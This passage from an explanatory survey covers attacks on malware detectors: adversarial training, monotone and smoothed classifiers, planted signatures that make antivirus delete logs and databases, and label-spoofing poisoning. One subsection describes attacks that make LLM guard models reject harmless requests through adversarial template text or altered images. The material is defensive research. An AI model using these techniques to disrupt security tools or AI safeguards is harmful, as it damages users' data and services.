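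VirusTotal can also make protection look better than it is. A file that 22 of 71 engines flag still evades detection if the victim uses one of the other 49. An attacker who knows which product the victim uses can keep changing the file until that product accepts it. The result also depends on when the test takes place, because some engines learn from submitted files.

Many intruders don't depend on evading a file classifier. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that attackers who use AI agents still mostly get in with stolen passwords or through unpatched software. Google found that these agents favour speed over stealth and leave traces that make them easier to catch. Its chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, told Hindustan Times (*Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*) that attackers mostly exploit known,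 unfixed problems, only faster and on a larger scale.

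## Can classifiers be hardened against evasion?

A defender can harden a classifier in two main ways. Adversarial training adds evasive files to the training data so that the model learns to catch them. The defender can also build the model so that edits of a certain kind or size provably cannot make it miss a malicious file. Both methods can greatly reduce evasion, but they usually make the detector less accurate on ordinary files, and neither protects against edits the defender did not allow for.

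A test of a defence shows little unless the attacker can adapt to that defence. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) notes that researchers broke six of nine defences accepted at a 2018 machine-learning conference months before the event, and another thirteen soon afterwards. A defence can look strong because it blocks one search method. For example, the neural networks in Biggio and colleagues' PDF experiments resisted plain gradient descent mainly because the search stalled.

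It also matters whether the attacks altered real programs and how many harmless files the hardened detector flags at a threshold a company could use. Kaspersky's experience in the 2021 competition showed that a detector can be hard to evade because it flags almost everything.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training prepares the model for the worst change that an assumed attacker could make. Researchers write this as a minimax problem:

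> minimise over θ the average of [ max over *z′* in Δ(*z*) of *L*(*s*(φ(*z′*)), *y*) ]

Here Δ(*z*) is the set of files the attacker can make from *z*, and *y* is the correct label. The loss *L* is large when the model's score is far from that label. The inner step finds the altered file with the highest loss, and the outer step adjusts the model's parameters θ to reduce that loss.

Nobody can check every file in Δ(*z*), so the defender runs an attack, labels the files that evade detection as malicious, retrains the model on them and repeats. Li, Li and colleagues (2021) conclude in their survey, *Arms Race in Adversarial Malware Detection*, that the effectiveness of this adversarial training is limited by how well the defender can identify the most powerful attack. They also found no theoretical evidence that protection against the examples used in training extends to other examples.

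### Hardening with REPLICANT

McFadden and colleagues also used their agent REPLICANT to harden Android detectors. In the black-box attack described earlier, one part of the agent decides when to submit the app, and another chooses which code fragment to add, excluding any that are redundant or conflict with existing code. In training, the agent gets at most 100 steps per app and earns 100 points for evading the substitute, more than it loses for edits and failed submissions. Nearly every submission fails at first, so the agent could learn never to submit. To prevent this, the team forced a submission every ten steps and did not count the result towards the agent's points.

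A defender has full access to the detector, so the agent used for hardening doesn't need to limit its submissions. It checks the detector's score after every edit, and its reward depends on how far the score fell. The team ran 15 rounds of hardening. In each round, they trained a new agent against the current detector, collected every evasive app the agent found during training, and retrained the detector with those apps included. With a fixed amount of training per round, the agents found few new evasive apps after the fifth round, so the team doubled the agents' training every five rounds.

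The team hardened seven types of detector in this way, all using Drebin's features, and repeated the process with the greedy attack APG. It then attacked the hardened detectors with malware from the two years after the training data. These are the average success rates:

| Attack | Detectors hardened with REPLICANT | Detectors hardened with APG |
|---|---|---|
| REPLICANT | 9.9% | 62.4% |
| APG | 16.3% | 35.6% |

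Hardening with REPLICANT gave better protection even against APG, probably because REPLICANT's agent tries many combinations while it is still learning, whereas APG's greedy choices rely on a small number of fragments. Some hardened classifiers were still more vulnerable than the averages suggest. APG succeeded 51.2% of the time against HCC, one of the neural networks hardened with REPLICANT.

The hardened detectors were less accurate on unaltered apps. McFadden and colleagues measured this with the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged apps that are malicious with the share of malware that the detector catches. In the first month of testing, the average F1 score was 80.4 without hardening and 74.8 after hardening with REPLICANT. The random forest lost only 1.5 points, while Sec-SVM fell from 78.7 to 60.8. Over three years, the hardened detectors averaged slightly higher than the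 unhardened ones (29.5 against 26.7), but both groups had become poor detectors by the end.

The attackers in this test did adapt, since they had the hardened detector and its scores. As in the black-box tests, they did not have to produce working apps. The study does not report false positives at a fixed threshold. A lower F1 score can mean more false positives, more missed malware or both, so these results would not tell a company how many extra harmless apps the hardened detectors would block.

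### Edits that were not in the training

Adversarial training reduces errors on the files in Δ(*z*) but does not directly limit errors on other files. McFadden and colleagues tested this by hardening detectors with only half of the code fragments. REPLICANT succeeded 8.7% of the time when the attacker had the same half, and 91.3% of the time when the attacker had all the fragments. The detectors had learned to discount the additions they had seen, but code from other harmless apps still lowered their scores. An attacker can obtain new fragments from any harmless app, so this is probably the study's most important result for anyone considering relying on adversarial training.

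Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, found a similar gap in success rates between two kinds of attack on AdvDA, a Windows malware detector that its operator regularly adapts to new malware. One attack used the gradient to change the list of features directly, within a limit on how far each feature could move. The other, MalGuise, altered real programs by rerouting some of their function calls through added code that does nothing useful. Without a defence, the first attack always succeeded and MalGuise succeeded 13% of the time.

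Training a detector against the feature attack cut that attack's success rate to as little as 3.2%, and training against MalGuise cut MalGuise's to 5.1%, but neither gave any protection against the other attack. This may be because the feature attack makes limited changes to many features, sometimes producing combinations that no real program has, while MalGuise reroutes calls, which can change a few features a great deal. A defender who trains only on altered feature lists may therefore be training the detector to catch files that no attacker can build.

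This study tested the detectors at three fixed false positive rates, which makes the losses in accuracy easier to interpret. Training on recent malware altered by MalGuise barely changed the detection rate for unaltered malware. Adding altered versions of older malware reduced MalGuise's success rate only from 5.1% to 3.2%, but it lowered detection by 32–44% and required 76.8 times the resources for training.

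Detectors also need regular retraining as software changes, and this can undo the hardening. When McFadden and colleagues updated their hardened detectors every month with 400 newly labelled apps, an attack's success rate rose from 0.1% to 19.4%. Adding one round of hardening to each update kept the rate at 0.6%, with almost no loss in F1 score compared with ordinary updates. But the team trained the attacking agent once and then left it unchanged. Against the hardened detectors before the updates, that agent succeeded 0.1% of the time, while REPLICANT succeeded 9.9% of the time when it could adapt to them. An attacker that adapts would probably also succeed more than 0.6% of the time against the detectors hardened at each update.

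### Monotone classifiers

A monotone classifier's score can never fall when a feature increases, so edits that only increase features can't lower it, even if the classifier was never trained on examples of them. Formally, if every feature in *x′* is at least as large as in *x*, then *s*(*x′*) ≥ *s*(*x*). A linear model is monotone if it has no negative weights. In the earlier linear example, four features with negative weights lowered a file's score from 2.3 to −0.1. Without negative weights, an attacker could add any number of features to a file that starts at 2.3 without lowering its score. The computer-game text that got malware past Cylance would not have helped against such a model.

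The defender can no longer use evidence that a file is harmless. *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) explains that training pushes the weights of features typical of harmless files towards zero, so the model effectively ignores them. A valid digital signature, for instance, no longer counts in a file's favour. The defender could instead count a missing signature against a file, but an attacker could then lower the score by adding a signature, so the model would no longer be safe against additions.

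Without this evidence, it is harder to tell unusual harmless programs from malware. *More Is Never Less* (2026) cites an earlier test in which monotone decision trees detected about 13% less malware, which the researchers saw as a trade-off for security. In *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions*, Kouzemtchenko (2018) started with a network that additions could not fool, then loosened the restriction to recover accuracy. Any negative weight this allows could give an attacker something to exploit.

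Even with suitable weights, a detector that averages evidence over a file can be evaded by adding harmless text. Suppose it gives three pieces of text suspicion scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, which average 0.4. Adding six harmless pieces that score 0.1 each lowers the average to 0.2, but the highest score is still 0.9. *More Is Never Less* therefore takes the maximum score over individual pieces of text, so that added text can't dilute the evidence. An older spam defence split each message into segments, but a spammer could still lower a segment's score by adding words to it.

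None of this protects against attackers who remove or hide material. Most of the PDF variants that evaded Hidost in Xu and colleagues' experiments had lost some objects and gained others. Encoding text or packing a program also removes features without stopping the malware from working.

### A guarantee that depends on the features

Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, turn the idea into a guarantee about real files. They start with a list of edits that the attacker can make, and write *z* ≤ *z′* if some sequence of those edits turns *z* into *z′*. The guarantee has two conditions:

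- No permitted edit lowers any feature, so *z* ≤ *z′* implies φ(*z*) ≤ φ(*z′*).
- The classifier is monotone, so φ(*z*) ≤ φ(*z′*) implies *s*(φ(*z*)) ≤ *s*(φ(*z′*)).

If both conditions hold and the detector flagged *z*, it will also flag *z′*, however many edits the attacker makes. The paper also proves a converse, that any detector that withstands the permitted edits is equivalent to a monotone classifier on some set of features. This result doesn't help much in building such a detector, because the only feature in that set could be the detector's own verdict.

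The condition on features is the difficult one. EMBER's features include the proportion of each byte value in a file, and an attacker can lower one proportion by adding other bytes. Gimenez and colleagues therefore chose 40 features that they considered hard to reduce without the malware's source code, such as the number of sections and the number of imported functions. They tested detectors by running eight attacks on 200 malicious Windows files that each detector had caught:

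| Features | Model | AUC | Files that withstood every attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 chosen | Neural network | 89.9% | 100% |
| 40 chosen | Monotone neural network | 69.0% | 100% |
| 40 chosen | Boosted decision trees | 92.3% | 99.0% |
| 40 chosen | Monotone boosted trees | 76.2% | 100% |
| EMBER | Neural network | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| EMBER | Monotone neural network | 87.4% | 71.5% |
| EMBER | Boosted decision trees | 97.5% | 75.0% |
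| EMBER | Monotone boosted trees | 92.7% | 73.5% |

AUC is the chance that a detector gives a random malicious file a higher score than a random harmless one, so guessing gives an AUC of 50%. With the 40 chosen features, making the models monotone lowered AUC by 16 to 21 percentage points. With EMBER's features, AUC fell by less, but the monotone models were slightly easier to evade than the ordinary ones.

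The attacks were too weak to show what the guarantee adds. An ordinary neural network with the same 40 features also withstood all of them, and each attack had only 60 seconds. The attacks changed real Windows files and queried the defended detector, but they were general-purpose tools, and the paper describes no attack designed to reduce the chosen features. AUC averages over every threshold, including many that would flag far too many harmless files, so it does not show how much malware these detectors would catch at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

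The guarantee also does not cover some realistic edits. Malware authors usually have their own source code and can reduce the number of imports directly. Someone without the source code can use a packer, and if the packed file has fewer imports or sections than the original, the guarantee does not apply.

The same team also built ERDALT, a detector that learns from examples which features an attacker can lower. If an attacker replaces a call to one Windows function with a call to an equivalent one, the count for the first function falls by one and the count for the second rises by the same amount, so their sum doesn't change. ERDALT learns weighted sums like this one, which did not fall in any of the example attacks, and passes them to a monotone network. An attacker gains nothing by combining known edits, because their changes to each sum add up and none of them is negative.

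This guarantee holds only if the training examples include every change to the features that the attacker can cause. In the experiment, ERDALT used 1,033 examples. Its AUC was 93.0%, and 96.0% of the test files withstood every attack. A simpler method dropped every feature that an example attack had lowered and used an ordinary random forest. Its AUC was 95.2%, and all of the test files withstood every attack. All of these attacks came from one software package, so neither result is much evidence of how the methods would handle unfamiliar edits.

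### Smoothing by deleting bytes

Randomised smoothing guarantees that a small edit anywhere in a file won't change the detector's verdict. In the version by Huang and colleagues, the detector makes many copies of the file and deletes each byte of each copy with probability *p*. A neural network classifies every shortened copy, and the detector flags the file if enough copies are classified as malicious. The team trained the network on shortened files so that it could classify them despite the missing bytes.

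The guarantee follows from how often the deletions remove an attacker's changes. If the attacker replaces *r* bytes, the chance that a copy has lost all of them is *pʳ*, and such a copy looks just like one made from the original file. If a share μ of the original's copies looked malicious, the share after the edit is at least

> μ − 1 + *pʳ*

The same bound covers any combination of *r* insertions, deletions or replacements. With *p* = 99.5% and a majority vote, a file is safe against any 138 edits if all its copies look malicious, and against any 101 if 90% of them do. The detector estimates μ from a sample of copies, so the certificate holds only with high probability.

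With this setting, the median file in the team's public collection had a certificate of 137 bytes, about 0.06% of its size. Accuracy was 96.5%, compared with 98.9% for the ordinary network. On a harder collection from VirusTotal, a certificate of only 68 bytes reduced accuracy from 98.9% to 86.9%. Huang and colleagues argue that even small certificates are useful, because when they ran a widely used set of hand-written detection rules, fewer than 128 bytes triggered 83% of the matches. *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (2024) objects that attackers can make much larger changes.

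Huang's team ran several published attacks on the ordinary and smoothed networks. They used *p* = 97%, which gives a median certificate of just 22 bytes:

| Attack | Median change | Success on public files, ordinary → smoothed | Success on VirusTotal files, ordinary → smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing header fields | 17 bytes | 0.6% → 0% | 1.0% → 0% |
| Editing the old MS-DOS header | 58 bytes | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
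| Moving code to a new section | 17.2 KB | 73.8% → 56.7% | 94.1% → 74.5% |
| Filling unused space | 34.7 KB | 57.9% → 85.3% | 96.0% → 43.9% |
| Adding sections from harmless programs (GAMMA) | 2.1 MB | 99.2% → 54.1% | 76.2% → 100% |

Only one attack was small enough for the certificate to cover, and it hardly ever worked even on the ordinary network. The larger attacks often succeeded, and smoothing made two of the results worse.

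The attacks that move code or fill unused space follow the network's gradient, which voting would normally hide. Huang and colleagues adapted them by averaging the network's scores over the shortened copies instead of counting votes. The adapted code-moving attack succeeded with 56.7% of the public files. When the team prepared the files against the ordinary network and then tried them on the smoothed one, only 0.4% succeeded, so a test without adaptation would have made smoothing look like an almost complete defence against this attack. GAMMA files prepared against the ordinary network, however, got past the smoothed one 99.6% of the time, so the 54.1% in the table understates what an attacker could do with GAMMA.

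These attacks edited real program files, and the team set the false positive rate at 0.5%. Testing at a fixed false positive rate is more useful than measuring AUC, but a rate of 0.5% would still mean about 5,000 false alarms for every million harmless files. Smoothing is also slow. The team's unoptimised software took about nine seconds to make 1,000 shortened copies of a 1 MB file.

The defender can enlarge the certificates for malicious files by flagging a file when only a small share of its copies look malicious. Huang and colleagues tested this while adjusting the underlying network to keep the false positive rate at 0.5%. At one such setting, the median certificate rose from 137 to 582 bytes for malicious files but fell from 137 bytes to 1 for harmless files. An attacker who wants to cause denial of service has a reason to make harmless files look malicious, and this setting leaves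 those files with almost no guaranteed protection. Huang and colleagues accept this because they think attackers have little reason to target harmless files in this way.

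## What happens when harmless files are made to look malicious?

An attacker can also do the opposite of evasion and make a harmless file look malicious. The security software then blocks, quarantines or deletes the file. A company whose antivirus software deletes its customer database has suffered a denial of service, even if no malware reached its computers.

In the earlier notation, the attacker starts with a harmless file *z* and looks for an altered version *z′* with *s*(φ(*z′*)) ≥ *t*. This is easier than ordinary evasion in one way, because there is no malicious behaviour to preserve. The harder part is getting the change into a file that someone else needs. An attacker who can edit that file directly could just delete it, so the attack is most useful where software copies text from strangers into important files, as mail programs, web servers and databases do.

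### Planting byte patterns

In 2014, the signature of an old virus, Stoned, appeared in the Bitcoin blockchain, the shared record of transactions that many users keep on their own computers. Microsoft Security Essentials mistook the blockchain file for malware and removed it. Nobody has established who put the signature there or why. In *Automatically Inferring Malware Signatures for Anti-Virus Assisted Attacks* (2017), Wressnegger, Freeman and colleagues investigated whether an attacker could cause such deletions systematically.

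The attacker first has to know which byte patterns will set off the scanner. Vendors keep their signatures secret, but anyone with a copy of the product can work out many of them. The team changed one part of a malicious file at a time and scanned the result. If the alarm stopped, that part contained some of the signature, so the team's software divided it into smaller pieces and repeated the test. The software then combined the results for all files that the scanner gave the same name. ClamAV's signatures are public, so the team used them to check the method. Three quarters of the recovered patterns differed from the originals by at most 4%.

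The team applied the method to ClamAV and four commercial antivirus products, using 9,969 malicious files that all five detected. On average, 38% of the signatures were byte patterns. Another 54% were hash sums, digital fingerprints of a whole file or a large part of it, which are of no use for this attack because the attacker would have to copy all of that content. The team then planted the byte patterns in harmless Windows programs, without regard to where they had appeared in the malware:

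| Scanner | Byte patterns recovered | Patterns that set off an alarm in a harmless program |
|---|---|---|
| ClamAV | 377 | 95% |
| Commercial product 1 | 255 | 89% |
| Commercial product 2 | 69 | 94% |
| Commercial product 3 | 93 | 58% |
| Commercial product 4 | 353 | 23% |

Overall, 68% of the patterns worked. Many matched things like compressed data or lists of imports, which had little to do with what the malware did. The fourth commercial product did much better than the others, apparently because it usually checked the context in which a pattern appeared. Vendors can therefore avoid much of this problem without giving up signatures.

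Wressnegger and colleagues demonstrated three ways to plant a pattern without access to the victim's files. The first used the log in which Linux records the username from every failed login. After guessing passwords, an attacker could try a username that contained a pattern, and ClamAV, if set to delete or quarantine malware, would remove the log along with the evidence of the guessing. In the second, a single email containing a pattern made an antivirus product delete or quarantine a user's whole inbox, because the Thunderbird mail program stored all the messages in one file. In the third, a website set a browser cookie with a pattern in its name. Another antivirus product then blocked the database in which Chrome kept all its cookies, and the user had to log in to websites again.

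A mail server with its own scanner may not stop such a message. Only 5.2% of the recovered signatures fully overlapped with another vendor's, so an attacker can choose a pattern that the server's scanner misses but the scanner on the victim's computer detects. A company could prevent this by using the same signatures in both places. Software makers can also limit the damage by storing content from different senders separately. Apple Mail, for instance, kept each message in its own file, so a planted pattern would make the user lose only the attacker's message.

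### Deleting databases remotely

In *EDR = Erase Data Remotely by Cooking Unforgettable (Byte) Signature Dish*, Bar and Cohen (2023) of the security company SafeBreach used planted patterns against servers. They reduced a malicious file to 15 characters, and Microsoft Defender still deleted the contents of any file consisting of those characters. Web servers log part of each request they receive, so a request containing those characters made Defender delete the server's log.

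Databases were a more serious target. Websites usually store usernames in a database, and if someone registered a username containing the pattern, Defender deleted the whole database. This worked with five widely used database systems on Windows, including MySQL and PostgreSQL, and on Linux computers running Kaspersky's EDR software. An ordinary registration form was enough in these demonstrations, although Techzine's *Vulnerability in Windows Defender leads to data loss* reports that attackers must first have access to the files or databases.

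SafeBreach told Microsoft about the problem in January 2023, and Microsoft released a patch in April under the identifier CVE-2023-24860. According to *EDR = Erase Data Remotely*, Bar and Cohen's slides for a 2024 conference talk, the patch stopped the database deletions they had reported, but attackers could still delete the logs of common web servers. Bar and Cohen say Microsoft rated the problems that remained after this patch "moderate DOS" and did not fix them immediately.

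In August 2023 the researchers reported that they could still delete MySQL databases stored in an older format. Microsoft released a second patch, for CVE-2023-36010, in December. The researchers then sent a third report, which again listed MySQL, MariaDB, PostgreSQL and MongoDB databases as vulnerable.

The second patch had also made Defender easier to evade. It exempted files that looked like the older database format, and Bar and Cohen found that a known malicious script could escape detection by imitating that format. Cylance had created a similar weakness by giving special treatment to a computer game. Exempting a type of file prevents false positives, but it also lets attackers evade detection by imitating that type.

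In response to the third report, Microsoft said that it had improved its detection and built-in exclusions, that customers could turn off automatic actions, and that its approach struck "a good balance". The dispute is partly about how much risk is acceptable. The researchers' evidence ends in early 2024, so it is of little use for judging current versions of Defender. Kaspersky initially said the problem was not a security vulnerability, but Techzine reports that the company later released a patch.

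In all of these deletions, the scanner matched a fixed byte signature, and no learned model's score was involved. According to Bar and Cohen, EDR products from CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and SentinelOne, which use machine learning, were not vulnerable. Techzine contradicts the researchers by listing the Palo Alto product as susceptible. Even if all three products resisted the planted patterns, that would be weak evidence that learned models are safe from induced false positives, because the attack was not designed to raise a model's score.

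### Raising a learned model's score

Kozák and Jureček (2025), in *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks*, tried to raise a detector's malware score for harmless programs. They reversed seven existing tools for disguising Windows malware, so that each tool kept editing a harmless program until the detector flagged it. Gradient-based tools now used the gradient to raise the score instead of lowering it, and tools that had added content from harmless programs now added content from malware.

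The harmless programs came from a clean installation of Windows 10. The detectors were EMBER's decision trees and MalConv. The results include only files that a tool actually altered, which mostly excludes files that the detector had already misjudged:

| Tool | Detector | Altered harmless files flagged | Altered malicious files missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the old MS-DOS header and its small program | MalConv | 97.6% | 56.0% |
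| Rewriting and extending that area | MalConv | 96.8% | 43.5% |
| Rewriting the header only | MalConv | 71.9% | 93.1% |
| MAB-Malware | MalConv | 65.0% | 91.0% |
| FGSM | MalConv | 31.0% | 42.2% |
| GAMMA | MalConv | 16.3% | 36.3% |
| MAB-Malware | EMBER trees | 84.1% | 74.8% |
| Random edits (AMG) | EMBER trees | 30.3% | 36.1% |

Some tools were better at making harmless files look malicious and others at disguising malware, with no clear pattern. For example, rewriting only the header worked better on malware, while rewriting a slightly larger area worked much better on harmless files. The experiment shows that an attacker can cause false positives in learned detectors by editing real files, with little new software. These attacks would probably succeed less often against a commercial product with a stricter threshold.

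It is less clear how an attacker would benefit. An attacker can plant a pattern in a server's log just by sending a web request, but getting a Windows program blocked requires altering the program and then persuading people to use the altered copy. Even then, the original keeps working for everyone else. Kozák and Jureček point out that software companies could lose money when antivirus products wrongly block their programs. Those losses would be much larger if the detector also began to flag the original program, which could happen if the altered copies ended up in its training data.

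### Blocking harmless requests to language models

Attackers can also cause false positives in the safety filters of language models. Many companies use a separate model, often called a guard model or safeguard, to check each request and reject unsafe ones. Other language models are trained to refuse unsafe requests themselves. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2024) studies ways to make these filters reject harmless requests, whereas most research on attacking them studies ways to get unsafe requests accepted.

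Their attack adds a short piece of text to the template that a user's software wraps around every request. The text starts out as an openly unsafe request. A search then shortens and scrambles it, keeping versions that still make the filter reject harmless requests. The team tested the resulting texts on general questions, programming tasks, mathematics, logic and reading comprehension. When the attackers had full knowledge of Llama Guard 3, an open guard model from Meta, about 30 characters of English words blocked 97.4% of the harmless requests.

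Some of these texts still contained fragments of alarming words, so a filter had some reason to react to them. But when the team banned a list of such words, texts of about 49 characters made the filter block 97.6% of requests, so it was reacting to more than a few obvious keywords.

An attacker who could see only the models' responses did less well. The attack succeeded 85.1% of the time against Llama Guard 3, 52.7% against OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and 15.5% against GPT-4o. Texts prepared on Llama Guard 3 caused 65.8% of requests to its predecessor to be blocked, but only 0.7% of requests to GPT-4o. Zhang and colleagues suggest that better reasoning protected GPT-4o, but they did not test this. These models are now old, so the figures do not show how well current ones would resist the attack.

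The team also tried two defences, one that randomly changes parts of each request and one that adds protective text. Both made the attack less successful, but with them the filters caught fewer than 30% of unsafe requests and wrongly rejected more than 10% of harmless ones.

The attacker in this study needs a way to change the user's template, such as a flaw in the user's software or a malicious template that the user installs. Someone with that much access could often do more damage in other ways. The main advantage of this attack is that it is hard to notice, because the user sees only refusals and may blame the company that runs the model.

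*The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on image filters that doesn't require access to the victim's computer. The attacker posts slightly altered pictures of everyday scenes online. When people download the pictures and submit them with their own requests, for example to an image-editing service, the guard model rejects them.

The attacker can't know what people will ask about a picture, so the image has to look unsafe to the guard model whatever text comes with it. The team adjusted each picture until the model's internal description of it resembled its descriptions of many unsafe images. The attack succeeded 38% of the time with one unsafe image as the target and 85% of the time with 100.

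The team tested the attack on four guard models, using pictures that the models normally accepted, paired with questions that the team had not used to prepare the attack. When each colour value could change by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255, the models rejected between 76% and 86% of the pictures. Halving that limit lowered the range only to 70–81%. Ordinary image processing gave limited protection. The attack's success rate against Llama Guard 3 Vision, the image version of Meta's model, fell from 78.4% to 71.2% with JPEG compression and to 61.4% with smoothing.

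The attacker could also choose which type of violation a picture would be flagged for. Llama Guard 3 Vision rejected about 80% of the pictures altered for this purpose under the intended category, such as violent crime. If a service penalises users for repeated violations, this could have consequences beyond a failed request.

The main limitation is that the attacker needs the guard model's weights. Pictures prepared against one guard model fooled another less than 4% of the time. Shi and colleagues suggest this could even help a company attacking a competitor, because the pictures would not disrupt the attacker's own service. A service is most exposed if it uses a published guard model unchanged. Gmail was exposed in a similar way because it used the public version of Magika.

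### From a false alarm to a training label

A false alarm can spread if others treat it as fact. VirusTotal's verdicts often become training labels, and antivirus makers use newly discovered malware to write signatures. An attacker who can influence those samples or labels can cause errors in future detectors.

Early work on this problem concerned systems that automatically wrote signatures for worms, malware that spreads by itself across networks. *Paragraph*, a 2006 paper by Newsome, Karp and Song, describes how Perdisci and colleagues attacked one such system, Polygraph, by sending harmless traffic designed to be mistaken for worm traffic. With this traffic among its worm samples, Polygraph could no longer produce an accurate signature.

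Newsome and colleagues showed that an attacker can mislead the system even when every sample has the correct label. Polygraph's simplest method built a signature from byte strings that appeared in every captured copy of the worm. The attacker therefore adds α decoy strings to the worm, each of which appears in any given copy with probability *p*. After the system has captured *s* copies, about α*pˢ* of the decoys will have appeared in all of them by chance and become part of the signature. A later copy escapes if it lacks any one of those decoys. The expected share of copies that escape is

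> 1 − *p*^(α*pˢ*)

With 400 decoys and 100 captured copies, the best value of *p* for the attacker is about 0.99. At that value, about 147 decoys enter the signature and 77% of later copies escape. In the paper's most favourable scenario for the defender, the worm infected 33% of vulnerable computers, whereas Polygraph could have stopped it at 0.5% without the decoys.

Besides causing false negatives, the attacker can put strings from ordinary traffic into the worm. The system must then either miss copies of the worm or block legitimate traffic.

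Kozák and Jureček found a much smaller effect when they put altered Windows files into the training data for a model made up of decision trees. At a contamination rate of 10% and a false positive rate of 1%, the model detected 83.9% of malware after training with altered harmless files and 86.1% after training with altered malware. The difference appeared when they combined files from several tools, but results for individual tools were mixed.

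### Engines that learned the wrong text

In *MalFusion*, a study presented at an IFIP networking conference in 2024, G and Faloutsos tested whether real antivirus engines detected altered malware. They took the source code of malware for connected devices such as routers, inserted extra characters into the text inside each program, such as its status messages, and added a function to restore the text when the program ran. The average number of VirusTotal engines that flagged the files fell from about 25 to about 2.5. Two weeks later, about 20 engines flagged the same altered files.

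The researchers then copied the altered text into a harmless program that sorts numbers. No engine had flagged the original program, but about seven flagged the version with the added text, and between 22 and 23 did a year later. The researchers counted a file as malware if at least eight engines flagged it. When they used the malware's original text instead, about 23 engines flagged the program immediately and about 36 did a year later.

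The altered text was arbitrary, so the engines probably did not associate it with malware before the researchers submitted it. One engine flagged an altered piece of text but not its original version. This is good evidence that an attacker can make antivirus engines treat arbitrary text as a sign of malware, and then use that text to get harmless software flagged. The number of detections also grew, which suggests that vendors were not finding and correcting the mistake.

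The study is weaker evidence of how often this would work on ordinary programs, because all the harmless files came from one 41-line program, compiled in ten ways, and the added text made up an unusually large part of each file. G and Faloutsos say that the engines "learn", but they observed only text matching. A trained model, an automatic signature generator or a human analyst could have picked out the text, and some engines may have relied on other engines' verdicts.

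### AndroVenom and label spoofing

In *Trust Under Siege* (2026), Lan, Demetrio and colleagues aimed a similar attack at people who train malware detectors. Their method, AndroVenom, makes VirusTotal's engines flag harmless Android apps so that the apps enter training datasets wrongly labeled as malware. They call this label spoofing.

AndroVenom adds a very small file to a harmless app's resources folder. The file doesn't affect what the app does, but antivirus products already recognise it as malware, so many engines flag the whole app. The software that calculates features for the learned detector ignores that folder, so the app's features, φ(*z*), do not change. The training data then contains the features of an ordinary harmless app labelled "malicious".

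The first stage worked on real engines. The team uploaded 160 of these apps to VirusTotal, and every one was flagged, by an average of 13 of the 62 engines. To check that the added file was responsible, the team also submitted 20,284 apps repackaged without such a file, and no engine flagged any of them.

In the first stage, adding the file to a harmless app makes existing scanners flag the app as malicious, which is an induced false positive. The second stage is poisoning of the training data, because a new model trained on the mislabelled apps can misjudge apps that nobody has altered. By contrast, an evasion attacker has to change each file that the detector is meant to misjudge.

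Lan and colleagues simulated the second stage to avoid contaminating public data. They used about 40,000 apps, half of them malicious, and trained detectors on 80% of them after changing the labels of some harmless apps. Three detectors used Drebin's features. The other two used MaMaDroid, which describes the order in which an app calls functions, and MalScan, which describes the network of calls between them. The table gives the share of malware detected at a false positive rate of 0.1%:

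| Features and model | No poisoning | 1% of training data poisoned | 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin, linear model | 60.1% | 56.9% | 39.7% |
| Drebin, decision trees | 85.2% | 83.9% | 76.8% |
| Drebin, neural network | 54.9% | 43.3% | 6.2% |
| MaMaDroid, random forest | 60.0% | 56.4% | 50.1% |
| MalScan, random forest | 67.8% | 66.0% | 62.8% |

According to the paper's introduction, poisoning 1% of the training data can reduce performance by 15% at low false positive rates. In the detailed results for the 40,000 apps, the losses were smaller, from 1.3 to 11.6 percentage points. The neural network had the largest loss, but its results varied widely between repetitions, with a standard deviation of 13.5 points. At a false positive rate of 1%, no detector lost more than two points. A small amount of random label spoofing therefore seems more of a nuisance than a way to make a detector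 useless, although poisoning 10% of the data seriously damaged some models.

In these tests, poisoning led to missed malware because the team adjusted the threshold to keep false positives constant. A company could instead set the threshold to detect 95% of malware and accept more false positives. For the linear model, the false positive rate would then rise from 1.7% without poisoning to 2.2% with 1% poisoning and 12.0% with 20% poisoning.

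Targeting a single app takes far less poisoned data. The team added slightly different versions of TikTok's features, all labelled as malware, to the training data. Five versions, about 0.015% of the training data, made four of the five detectors flag the unaltered TikTok app in every trial at a false positive rate of 1%. The fifth, the neural network, flagged it in 80% of trials. Overall detection rates changed little, so a routine accuracy test would probably not reveal the attack.

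The threshold also made a large difference. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the linear model never flagged TikTok, even with 1,000 poisoned versions. The decision trees did not flag it with five versions but did in 80% of trials with 100. The two random forests still flagged it in 80% and 90% of trials with only five versions.

The 0.015% figure therefore depends on the model and on how many false positives its operator accepts. It also comes from one target app, and the team created the poisoned versions as lists of features rather than as working apps. A real attacker would have to make slightly different copies of the app, get enough engines to flag them, and hope that whoever assembles the training data includes them.

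Lan and colleagues call the targeted attack an integrity attack and use "denial of service" only for the general loss of accuracy. However, the targeted attack is the one that could get a legitimate, unaltered app blocked.

The team tried to remove the poisoned data with a filter that discards a training example when the most similar examples have a different label. This failed against the targeted attack because the poisoned versions of TikTok most resembled one another, and all had the same false label. With 100 poisoned versions and a false positive rate of 1%, every detector still flagged TikTok in at least 90% of trials. The filter could also make detectors miss much more malware when there was no attack. In one setting, it reduced MaMaDroid's detection rate from 58.9% to 12.1% at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

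Checking the labels may be more promising than looking for unusual features. AndroVenom works because the antivirus engines examine a part of the app that the learned detector ignores, much as Zombie ZIP works because a scanner and a loader read the same archive differently. Someone assembling training data could check whether the engines flagged an app because of a single file in its resources folder and, if so, leave the app out until an analyst has examined it. Lan and colleagues did not test this check, and an attacker could respond by hiding the content the engines recognise elsewhere.

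## Can an attacker overload a detector or its analysts?

A single induced false positive may block a file that somebody needs. Thousands at once can overwhelm the analysts who review the alarms, even if the software blocks nothing. An attacker can also overload the detector's computers with files that take far longer to examine than ordinary ones. The two problems need different defences, because it takes many alarms to overload analysts, while a few well-chosen files may be enough to overload a computer.

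### Flooding the analysts

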